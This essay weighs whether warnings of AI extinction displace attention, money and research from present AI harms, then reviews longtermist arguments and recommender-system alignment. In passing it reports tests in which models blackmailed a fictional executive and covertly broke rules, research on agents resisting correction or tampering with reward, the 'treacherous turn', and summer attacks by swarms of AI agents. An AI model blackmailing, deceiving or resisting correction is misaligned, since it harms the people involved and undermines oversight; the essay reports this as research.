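If warnings about extinction distract the public, people who have just read them should worry less about discrimination or misinformation than people who have not. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this prediction on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

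Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential risk, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* to produce the texts, so they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened.

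The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted *P* value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
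| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. On most measures, they did not reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased it. Participants in the third experiment, regardless of what they had read, also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

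One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment found no such fall. Its unadjusted *P* value of 0.45 implies that the true effect probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely among Americans. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so a distraction effect in Britain remains possible.

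Even a flawless experiment of this kind would leave much of premise 3 untested, because a participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a foundation has to divide its money between them. Hoes and Gilardi also measured the effect of one short reading session, and people who read about extinction every day for months might react differently. Headlines may not be the main way the AI safety community influences policy. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a movement that often put closed-door meetings and money ahead of public engagement.

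Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions from the experiments than the results support. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, reasonably concludes that the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

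Talk of extinction may also affect the public less than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy organisations, argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They find that concern rises when people hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and damage to mental health. If they are right, extinction warnings do little to distract the public from present harms, but campaigners who lead with extinction may miss a chance to get people to act on AI at all.

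### Research

Displacement in research would mean fewer papers on present harms than there would otherwise have been, or researchers leaving that work for the safety field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, contains relevant counts, though they did not set out to measure either effect. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those that were not mainly about either field, which left 6,442. They assigned a paper to one field if all the keywords it matched came from that field's list, and otherwise called it mixed.

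The study classed 2,874 papers as safety, 2,959 as ethics and 609 as mixed. The slightly higher number of ethics papers is some evidence that safety had not crowded ethics out of these conferences. But the balance depends on the choice of conferences. Two of the twelve, AIES and FAccT, specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI, and they supplied 1,349 of the papers. If all of those were ethics papers, the other ten conferences published only 1,610 ethics papers against 2,874 on safety. The totals also combine six years, so they don't show whether the share of ethics papers rose or fell during that time, and they exclude the technical reports in which AI companies publish much of their safety research.

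The keywords are a further weakness. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords alone had false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model corrected much of this, and agreed with two human annotators on 109 and 113 of 120 decisions about which papers to keep. But the keywords still determine whether a paper is classed as safety, ethics or mixed, and they do not separate research on future systems from research on present ones. The safety list includes "power-seeking" and "shutdown problem", which belong to the takeover debate, but also "jailbreaking" (getting around a chatbot's restrictions) and even "testing". A paper on stopping today's chatbots from explaining how to make a weapon would probably count as safety, so the 2,874 papers are not a measure of long-range research.

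Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to measure how separate the two fields are. They measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of co-authorship links that join two researchers from the same field. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both of the others because a link between the fields counts against each field separately but only once in the total. Together, the percentages imply that of every 1,000 links, about 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers and 169 cross between the fields. If people chose co-authors regardless of field, about 500 would cross.

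That calculation has no separate category for authors who have published work matching both lists, though they are more than half of the authors in the network (2,328 of 4,564). The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how the calculation sorts them.

Other results also make the gap look smaller than the headline figure does. Roytburg and Miller state in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Their detailed results are about authors, and the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so the concentration comes mostly from a few people having very many co-authors, whatever their field. Chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one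 ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% under random labels. They connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are less connected to each other than to safety researchers.

Even if ethics and safety researchers never wrote papers together, that would not show that one field was displacing the other. Surgeons and psychiatrists seldom do, and neither group shrinks as a result. To test for displacement, someone could use the same data to count how many authors moved from ethics to safety after interest in existential risk grew in 2023, and how many moved the other way.

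Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, suggests how AI safety could draw people away from work on present harms. From spring 2022, she and colleagues at Princeton studied what people in AI safety call field-building, which includes grants, community events and career advice. She found that a growing number of newcomers had no attachment to effective altruism or longtermism but still had to pass through institutions shaped by those ideas. A graduate with a general interest in making AI less harmful might therefore find a paid route into research on AI takeover before finding one into auditing. This could plausibly displace talent, but Ahmed does not show how many of these graduates would otherwise have studied present harms.

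Long-range work may also be too small a part of published safety research to crowd out much else. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched academic databases up to 1 November 2023, followed references from influential papers, kept 383 of nearly 2,800 results, and sorted them by type of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, for example in classifiers that fail when some of their training data are mislabelled. The smallest deals with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that resist correction or tamper with their own reward, and includes the few papers that treat AI as an existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025) writes in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a summary for a general audience, that only "a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk.

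The review probably understates the amount of long-range work. Its search covered any paper on machine learning whose title, abstract or keywords included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so the results include a lot of ordinary engineering. It también excluded LessWrong and similar forums, as well as most papers without peer review, and research on AI takeover often appears in these places first. Critics also have less reason to be reassured by the review than it may seem, because a paper on mislabelled data is about present systems but is unlikely to help someone whom a hiring tool has rejected because of a disability.

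### Money

Foundations publish their grants, so money is easier to trace than talent. The Ford Foundation, one of the usual funders of work on present harms, raised its grants after the open letter and the extinction statement of spring 2023, at least in the first few months, whereas it should have cut them if talk of extinction had drawn money away from this work. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Its support for DAIR, the institute that published the Stochastic Parrots authors' reply to the open letter, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. The MacArthur Foundation gave AI for the People, another advocacy group, $200,000 over two years in 2021 and $350,000 over two years in 2023. On 1 November 2023, ten American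 philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms.

These figures count against the most immediate form of displacement, but they don't rule out a slower one. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant and may have decided on some of these grants before the open letter appeared. The figures also cover only a handful of well-known organisations, and a small, little-known group might have found fundraising harder.

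The ten philanthropies' pledge is hard to compare with the $336 million from Open Philanthropy that AlgorithmWatch cites, because the pledge has no timetable and Open Philanthropy has already directed its money. Neither figure includes what companies spend on their own staff, which is hard to classify as spending on ethics or on safety. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that in 2024 Google moved 90% of an ethics group called the Responsible Innovation Team into its Trust and Safety team. That could count as a cut to ethics or an addition to safety, although the same people might be doing much the same work.

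Research on present harms and research on long-term risk also have different philanthropic donors, so they are less likely to compete directly for money. The Ford Foundation, for example, would have to change its priorities before its money went to long-range research. Competition is much more likely within a single budget. Albergotti reports that the mandate of the US government's AI Safety Institute, then newly created, ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills. An official there who spends the year testing whether models help people build weapons cannot use that time to work on privacy.

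The broad mandate also worried people on the other side of the debate. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that the project of keeping AI from killing everyone and the project of making banks' AI lend fairly should have different names. Others in the industry feared that including bias and diversity would turn safety into a partisan issue and weaken support for all of it. These critics were making the distraction argument in reverse, that present harms take attention from catastrophic ones, and they had no better evidence for it than there is for the original.

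### Laws and summits

If attention to future risk displaced attention to present harms in politics, the effect would show in agendas, laws and the workload of regulators. The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the organisers explained that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. But the fourth roundtable was about democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness, so Ahmed overstated the case in writing that the summit's idea of safety did not cover people who had lost state benefits or been refused asylum because of AI errors, and was instead about "a future hundreds of years from now".

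The organisers' argument is reasonable, since a benefits office can correct its own software without an international treaty. It would be less convincing if those existing processes had lost staff, money or ministers' time to the new agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms, including environmental ones. The summit's programme fits that description, but a two-day programme is weak evidence of what governments did for the rest of the year.

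In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November of that year, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and electoral interference, among other subjects. Talk of extinction did not stop politicians from taking up these subjects in 2023. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so neither the bills nor the order did much lasting good for the people they were meant to protect.

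A committee of the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did not rule out catastrophe, but its near-term concerns included cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. The essay objects that even this choice between doom and immediate harms describes the situation of poorer countries badly. It mentions the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before large language models existed, and argues that wealthy countries' talk of existential risk encourages investment whose burdens fall on people elsewhere.

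*Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 sets of guidelines and recommendations, sorts them by whether they are concerned with problems of current AI, hypothetical problems of future AI, or both. Someone could apply the same categories to documents from each year since 2020 to test whether concern with current problems shrank as concern with future ones grew.

### News coverage and the Coxon resignation

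Google searches are a rough measure of public attention. After existential risk became news in spring 2023, searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" were all higher than they had been between the launch of ChatGPT and that spring, while searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell. But general interest in AI was also rising, which could have hidden a distraction effect. In a simple statistical model that allows for this, when searches about existential risk rise by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fall by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rise by 0.3. Most of the other estimated effects are close to zero. The model assumes that nothing except interest in AI affects both kinds of search, which is unlikely, so even the copyright result is weak evidence of displacement.

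The events of September 2026 are stronger evidence for the critics. Coxon's post announcing his resignation from Anthropic drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and CNN, the *Wall Street Journal* and *WIRED* interviewed him. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that his claims prompted Amodei and the heads of other AI companies to call for a slowdown.

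In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this with the response to the attacks by swarms of AI agents that summer. Those attacks got "a smattering of headlines", by their estimate orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon later received. They argue that hacks are in the news every day and these had done no known harm to ordinary people, whereas extinction is visceral. They add that safety researchers were frustrated that the public had ignored the attacks, and were ready to talk to journalists as soon as something newsworthy happened. In their view, the media favour existential risk over dangers with better evidence behind them.

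They do not give a count of articles, but a difference that large would probably remain after a careful count. It still isn't evidence of displacement, because the attacks had received little coverage before Coxon resigned. The attacks are also a poor stand-in for present harms in general, since people who worry about takeover were among those most alarmed by them. A comparison with news about biased hiring or exploited data workers would test the critics' claim more directly.

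The resignation may even have brought the attacks more publicity. Coxon called the Hugging Face attack and similar events "warning shots", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, and articles in Mint and from Texas Public Radio also covered the incidents. The attacks may have drawn attention to the resignation too. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the attack and other AI news that year had made people outside the industry more attentive before Coxon spoke. However, Coxon had a reason to mention rogue agents, because they supported his warning, but no such reason to mention Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday.

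There is at least one clear case of crowding out, though a very small one. *AI 185 preference cascade*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, welcomed the fact that everyone was finally talking about extinction, but admitted that several of its items would have had their own posts in a normal week, including a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. A writer with limited time has to drop something, and so does a newspaper's technology desk. Critics would have cause to complain if the desk dropped a story about algorithmic discrimination, but not if it dropped one about a new phone.

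Future risks and present harms may compete less for the attention of the public as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people express a lot of concern about AI when asked about it, but that only about half a percent of Americans name it, or advances in technology generally, as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls. Because AI gets so little attention, a frightening story about it could draw most of its audience from unrelated subjects.

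Narayanan and Kapoor think warnings of existential risk from AI are sincere but wrong, and that they harm AI safety. Yet superintelligence played no part in their best example of neglect, which is pandemic preparation. At least eleven high-level panels have recommended ways to prepare for pandemics since 2009, and governments never carried out most of the recommendations. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preventing one. Job applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool can't count on even relief, because the tool harms people one at a time and may never cause a disaster that politicians would respond to.

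## How do researchers defend long-range work?

Even if research on AI takeover takes some money and talent away from work on present harms, its defenders can still think it worth doing. They give four reasons: a catastrophe would destroy an enormous future, it would kill people alive today, preparation takes time, and too few other people are willing to do the work. These reasons rest on different assumptions about ethics and about when powerful AI will arrive, so an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others.

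### The size of the future

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars and that ten billion people could live around each. On these assumptions, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should focus on minimising existential risk rather than on developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish in space for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that future, and raising the probability of getting there by one percentage point would gain about as much. Nobody today could delay settlement by anything like ten million years,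 so safety matters more than speed.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, apply similar reasoning to how societies and individuals spend money and how people choose careers. They argue that in these decisions every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which begins about a century from now. They add that such options do much more good in the far future than in the near future. For comparison, they use one of the best-evidenced ways of helping people now, insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000. They then take these rough estimates of how many people could live in the future:

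| Where civilisation spreads | Future lives | Future lives if conscious digital beings are possible |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| The Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

The larger scenarios can dominate the calculation even if they are unlikely. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, whereas a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the total.

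A billion dollars' worth of bednets would save 250,000 lives. Even on the smallest estimate in the table, which puts 10¹⁴ lives at stake, a billion dollars of research would do as much good if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in 400 million. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on a controversial assumption about how to treat very small probabilities.

### Thorstad's arithmetic

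In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and a revised version, *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that humanity has to survive every century of a long future to enjoy it. People who warn of extinction usually say that the risk is high, and if it stays high, the future is probably short. His objection doesn't reject expected value or give future people less weight.

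His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, assumes that each century carries the same extinction risk *r* and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

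Suppose a research programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything expected afterwards, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore (*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*, which does not depend on the level of risk.

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries of human life. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century from 80% to 90% and the value of the future to 4.5*v*, a gain of 0.5*v*. If *r* is 2%, the future is worth 49*v*, and halving this century's risk still adds 0.5*v*. Even removing all of this century's risk would add at most *v*.

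Thorstad tries several changes to the model that might rescue the astronomical figures. In each of these cases the risk is 20% and the programme cuts it by 10%, for example from 20% to 18%, which would be worth 0.1*v* in the original model:

- if the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, the gain is 0.5*v*;
- if it grows with the square of time, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times as much, the gain is 4.5*v*;
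- if the programme cuts the risk in every future century, and the value of a century stays constant, the gain is about 0.56*v*.

None of these is astronomical, but half a century of human life is still a great deal. If ten billion people live in each century and the risk is 20%, surviving this one is worth 50 billion lives. A billion dollars of research would then match the bednets if it lowered the risk by one in 200,000. That reduction is 2,000 times as large as the one in 400 million required earlier, but a good research programme might still achieve it. Thorstad's objection therefore leaves room for long-range research, but its defenders can no longer rely only on how many people could live in the future.

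In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that correcting three common errors makes the value of reducing existential risk much lower than leading estimates. One error is overlooking how risk accumulates. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post critical of his conclusions, gives the example that even a 0.001% chance of extinction every thousand years leaves humanity with less than a 0.005% chance of lasting a billion years.

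### If the dangerous period ends

The main reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Many people who think the risk is currently high believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", an idea that Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, we have gained the technology to destroy ourselves but have not yet learned to manage it, and humanity will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries.

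Thorstad agrees that this could restore the astronomical value of reducing risk. The table gives his figures for a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
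| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

(The running text of both papers gives 160*v* for two centuries of danger followed by a 0.1% risk, but the formula and the table give 16*v*.) In that case, halving this century's risk would add about 80 centuries of human life instead of half a century. But the gain is this large only if the dangerous period is short. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries and about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty, so any safety after that hardly affects the calculation.

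The reply also works only if the later risk is extremely low, and to get from 20% to 0.1%, it has to fall by a factor of 200. Thorstad doubts that the usual explanations can account for such a fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting as one instead of as rival nations. But India and China each have over 15% of the world's population, so a united world would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country has now. Its reason to invest in survival would therefore be less than seven times as strong. Even for a country with 5% of the world's population, the increase would be only twentyfold.

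Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic explanation. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but notes that it treats consumption as the source of danger, while most of the people it is meant to support worry about technology. Safety research can also create risks, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be misused to deflect one towards it.

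A superintelligence that shared our values might end the dangerous period in another way, by preventing engineered pandemics, wars and the release of hostile AI systems. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside as too complicated for one paper, although it is the one that matters most for alignment research. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises that the argument may need. They include Carlsmith's claims about the danger of misaligned systems, as well as the premises that an aligned system could remove the remaining risks, that the resulting future would be good, and that morality requires us to care about its size.

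Bernard does not give probabilities and says that some of his premises may be unnecessary, but he still thinks it reasonable to give the whole story a low probability. A defender can answer that a low probability is enough. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and that the risk then falls to 0.01%. That possibility alone adds 1.6*v* to the value of the 10% cut, sixteen times what the simple model gives. The reasoning is correct, but a funder who followed it would be acting mainly on a scenario that is 99% likely to be false. Critics are also right about some of what they suspect of this particular defence, because only an extraordinarily capable AI could keep every other risk that low for thousands of centuries.

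### People alive today

Most people who fear extinction can defend this work by counting only people alive today, without an argument about distant galaxies. If a programme lowers the probability that AI kills all eight billion of them by one in ten thousand, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many with bednets would cost $3.2 billion if the cost per life stayed at $4,000.

In April 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander complained to the effective altruism community that people kept introducing AI alignment with a lecture on the moral worth of descendants in the year 30,000. In *"Long-termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander (2022) thought it more persuasive, and just as accurate, to tell anyone under about 50 that unaligned AI might kill them and everyone they know. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031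 and 50% by 2052. *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, in the newsletter Slow Boring, likewise says that trying to curb existential risk seems important even without any big philosophical ideas.

Alexander did find cases where longtermists and everyone else would disagree. Suppose we can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, or prevent a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of happening and would kill all ten billion people in the world. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who ignores future generations, while a longtermist would prefer to prevent the war. But he admitted that he had invented the guaranteed option to make the two sides disagree, and he doubted that such choices arise in practice.

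One weakness of this defence is that nobody knows how to measure the small probabilities it relies on. A charity can count how many children die in villages with and without bednets, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.99%. Estimates of the overall risk are also very uncertain. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, discussed below, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, says he has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

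In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that much alignment research, however well intended, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever has it, including the ability to create dangerous technologies more easily. A system that reliably obeys its owner does not remove that danger.

Alexander accepted part of the objection about measurement. By his calculation, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which a good charity could save for about $30 million. But he said we cannot reliably calculate probabilities that small, and that $30 million could probably buy a much larger reduction in the risk.

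Defenders can reply more fully that the small number is one team's share of a larger one. If the whole field of alignment research lowered the risk from 10% to 9%, it would save 80 million expected lives, and each of a hundred equally useful teams could claim 800,000. A funder would then need to judge only whether the field as a whole makes a noticeable difference, much as a health ministry can support cancer research without knowing which laboratory will find a cure. That question is easier but still requires judgement, and the argument does not answer Nielsen, who thinks much of the field may be increasing the risk.

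Unlike the argument about future generations, this defence also depends on when the dangerous systems arrive. If they arrive in 2098, most people alive today will already have died, so anyone who rejects longtermism and expects a date that late has much less reason to fund the work now. If they could arrive within a decade or two, as many forecasters now think possible, almost everyone has a stake in the work.

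Concern for living people supports long-range work less strongly than longtermism does. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would shorten the lives of the roughly six billion people then alive by about 40 years each. If none of them could expect to benefit from the settlement of space, he thought reducing this risk should be "a very important but not completely dominating concern", comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. But if advanced technology could greatly extend their lives, they would also have a reason to want it before they died of old age.

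The philosopher William MacAskill raised the same difficulty in a comment on Alexander's post. He warned that people who care only about their own generation might hear how much AI could do for them, decide that the risk of misalignment was small by comparison, and campaign for AI to be built faster.

### Starting before the danger arrives

Russell argues for starting early because preparation takes time. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in fifty years, he has said, nobody would wait until the forty-ninth to begin working on a defence. He has also answered Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars with a different comparison, a plan to move humanity there without considering what people would breathe or eat. On this argument, when to start depends on the amount of work as well as on when the danger will come, and nobody knows how long alignment will take.

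In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky roughly estimates how much more time would help. He hopes researchers will learn to read the internal workings of AI systems well enough to tell whether a system is deceiving them. He expects them to achieve at least this if very powerful AI is several decades away, but puts the chance at around 50% if it is less than a decade away. He is less confident about harder goals, such as understanding a system's reasoning in detail or rewriting its aims directly.

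Delaying powerful AI would also give researchers more time. But according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), a superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, so a delay would expose humanity to those risks for longer. If they amount to 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. That is worth accepting if the extra research lowers the risk from AI from 10% to 8%, but not if it lowers it from 1% to 0.8%. Starting the research ten years earlier provides the same extra time without adding that risk.

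The asteroid comparison leaves out the difficulty of predicting what future AI will be like. Astronomers can work out an asteroid's size and path decades in advance, but in 2014 nobody could describe the systems that companies would be selling ten years later, so early work may aim at the wrong kind of system. Karnofsky calls a version of this "the lab mice problem", because studying today's AI to learn about tomorrow's may be like studying human medicine using only mice. When he wrote, he thought AI systems were not yet advanced enough to show the behaviour researchers most wanted to study, such as deceiving and manipulating people. He also warned that lessons from systems with humanlike abilities might not hold for systems with far greater abilities.

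The field's history offers some evidence on both sides. The early work with the clearest practical success is probably the 2017 research by Christiano and his colleagues on learning from human preferences, which used existing machine learning and later helped OpenAI train ChatGPT. Three years earlier, Soares and Fallenstein had written about how agents could trust their own successors. That theory still has no comparable use in existing systems, although its defenders could say that the systems it was meant for do not exist yet.

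The same success also illustrates Nielsen's worry. Training on human preferences made language models much more pleasant to use, and ChatGPT's popularity helped attract investment that paid for more powerful models. Alignment researchers developed the technique to prepare for advanced AI, but it may have left them less time to prepare.

Experiments have partly solved the lab mice problem since Karnofsky wrote. In the tests described earlier, models blackmailed a fictional executive and secretly broke rules, so researchers no longer have to wait for a system that can deceive them. The researchers looked for covert behaviour partly because earlier writers had explained why a capable system might hide its aims. Bostrom described the treacherous turn more than a decade before anyone could test a commercial model for anything like it. A sceptic could still conclude that waiting was sensible, since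 these experiments became possible only when the models improved. But early work can be useful without producing a technique, if it helps later researchers decide what to test.

This argument supports some long-range work, but not every project described as preparation. Ideas about which failures to expect take little effort to develop and may still apply if the technology changes. A detailed mathematical design for an agent takes more effort and depends on a guess about how people will build agents.

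### Work that few others would do

A research field with little money usually still has good projects to fund, so an extra dollar does more good there than in a crowded one. If each doubling of a field's budget lowers the risk by the same amount, another $1 million does nearly ten times as much in a field that spends $10 million as in one that spends $100 million. Defenders of alignment research have long argued that it was one of the poorly funded fields. In 2022 MacAskill thought that a sane world would be doing far better on global catastrophic risks even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years.

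The simplest version of this argument is out of date in 2026. Safety papers are about as common as ethics papers at the leading conferences, and Open Philanthropy alone has directed hundreds of millions of dollars to the field. AI companies also have commercial reasons to do much of the work themselves. A chatbot that doesn't follow instructions loses customers, so its developer will pay to make it more reliable even without charitable funding.

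Some narrower kinds of research may still be neglected. A company has much less reason to fund a theory that may take fifteen years to finish, or an experiment that might show it should not release its next product. Many safety papers are about present systems, so very few people may be studying how to keep control of much more capable ones. MacAskill drew attention to another possible gap in the research, the risk that people solve the technical problem and then use AI to lock in bad values. He thought humanity could lose much of the future's value this way.

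Critics can use the same argument from neglect to support near-term work. Employers buy hiring software, and the applicants it rejects rarely have the money to commission an audit of it. If neglect is a reason to fund theories of superintelligence, it is also a reason to fund those audits. A defender who wants to rank the two has to compare the size of the dangers or the chances of reducing them, because neglect is only a sign that cheap opportunities may remain. Some neglected problems are also bad places to spend money, since people may have avoided them because they had no idea how to make progress.

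In his comment, MacAskill doubted that longtermists and people focused on the near term agreed about what to do. Even if they did, he wrote, the agreement was very fragile and could easily end as more money and attention went to existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism, a claim about the value of a little more work on a few risks. Those arguments do not show that the far future would still deserve priority after the world had invested heavily in it, and Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about whether it would. If it would not, each large donation to takeover research weakens the case for the next one, and at some point auditing hiring software becomes a better use of the money.

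## What does alignment work on present systems look like?

Alignment work on present systems can include auditing hiring software, though an audit usually finds a fault and leaves somebody else to fix it. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, video sites, news apps and online shops, are a fuller example because companies have spent years changing them to serve values other than clicks. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) describe several of these changes in *What are you optimizing for?* and treat them as cases of value alignment. They want recommendations to fit the goals of users, designers and society as a whole.

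### How platforms dealt with clickbait

Early recommender systems often ranked items by how likely a user was to click on them. Clicks are easy to count, but ranking by them favors articles with attention-grabbing titles, whether or not the articles are any good.

Designers responded by looking for measures that were harder to game. Companies including Yahoo and Facebook began to use dwell time, how long a user stays on a page before returning to the recommendations. Facebook also compared how many people clicked on a post with how many shared it.

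| | Sensational title | Plain title |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Average time on the page | 5 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Total time on the page | 500 seconds | 2,400 seconds |

Ranking articles by the total time readers spend on them, instead of by clicks, puts the plain article ahead of the sensational one. But time spent is also only a proxy, because a reader may spend a full minute on a rambling article looking for a fact that the title led them to expect.

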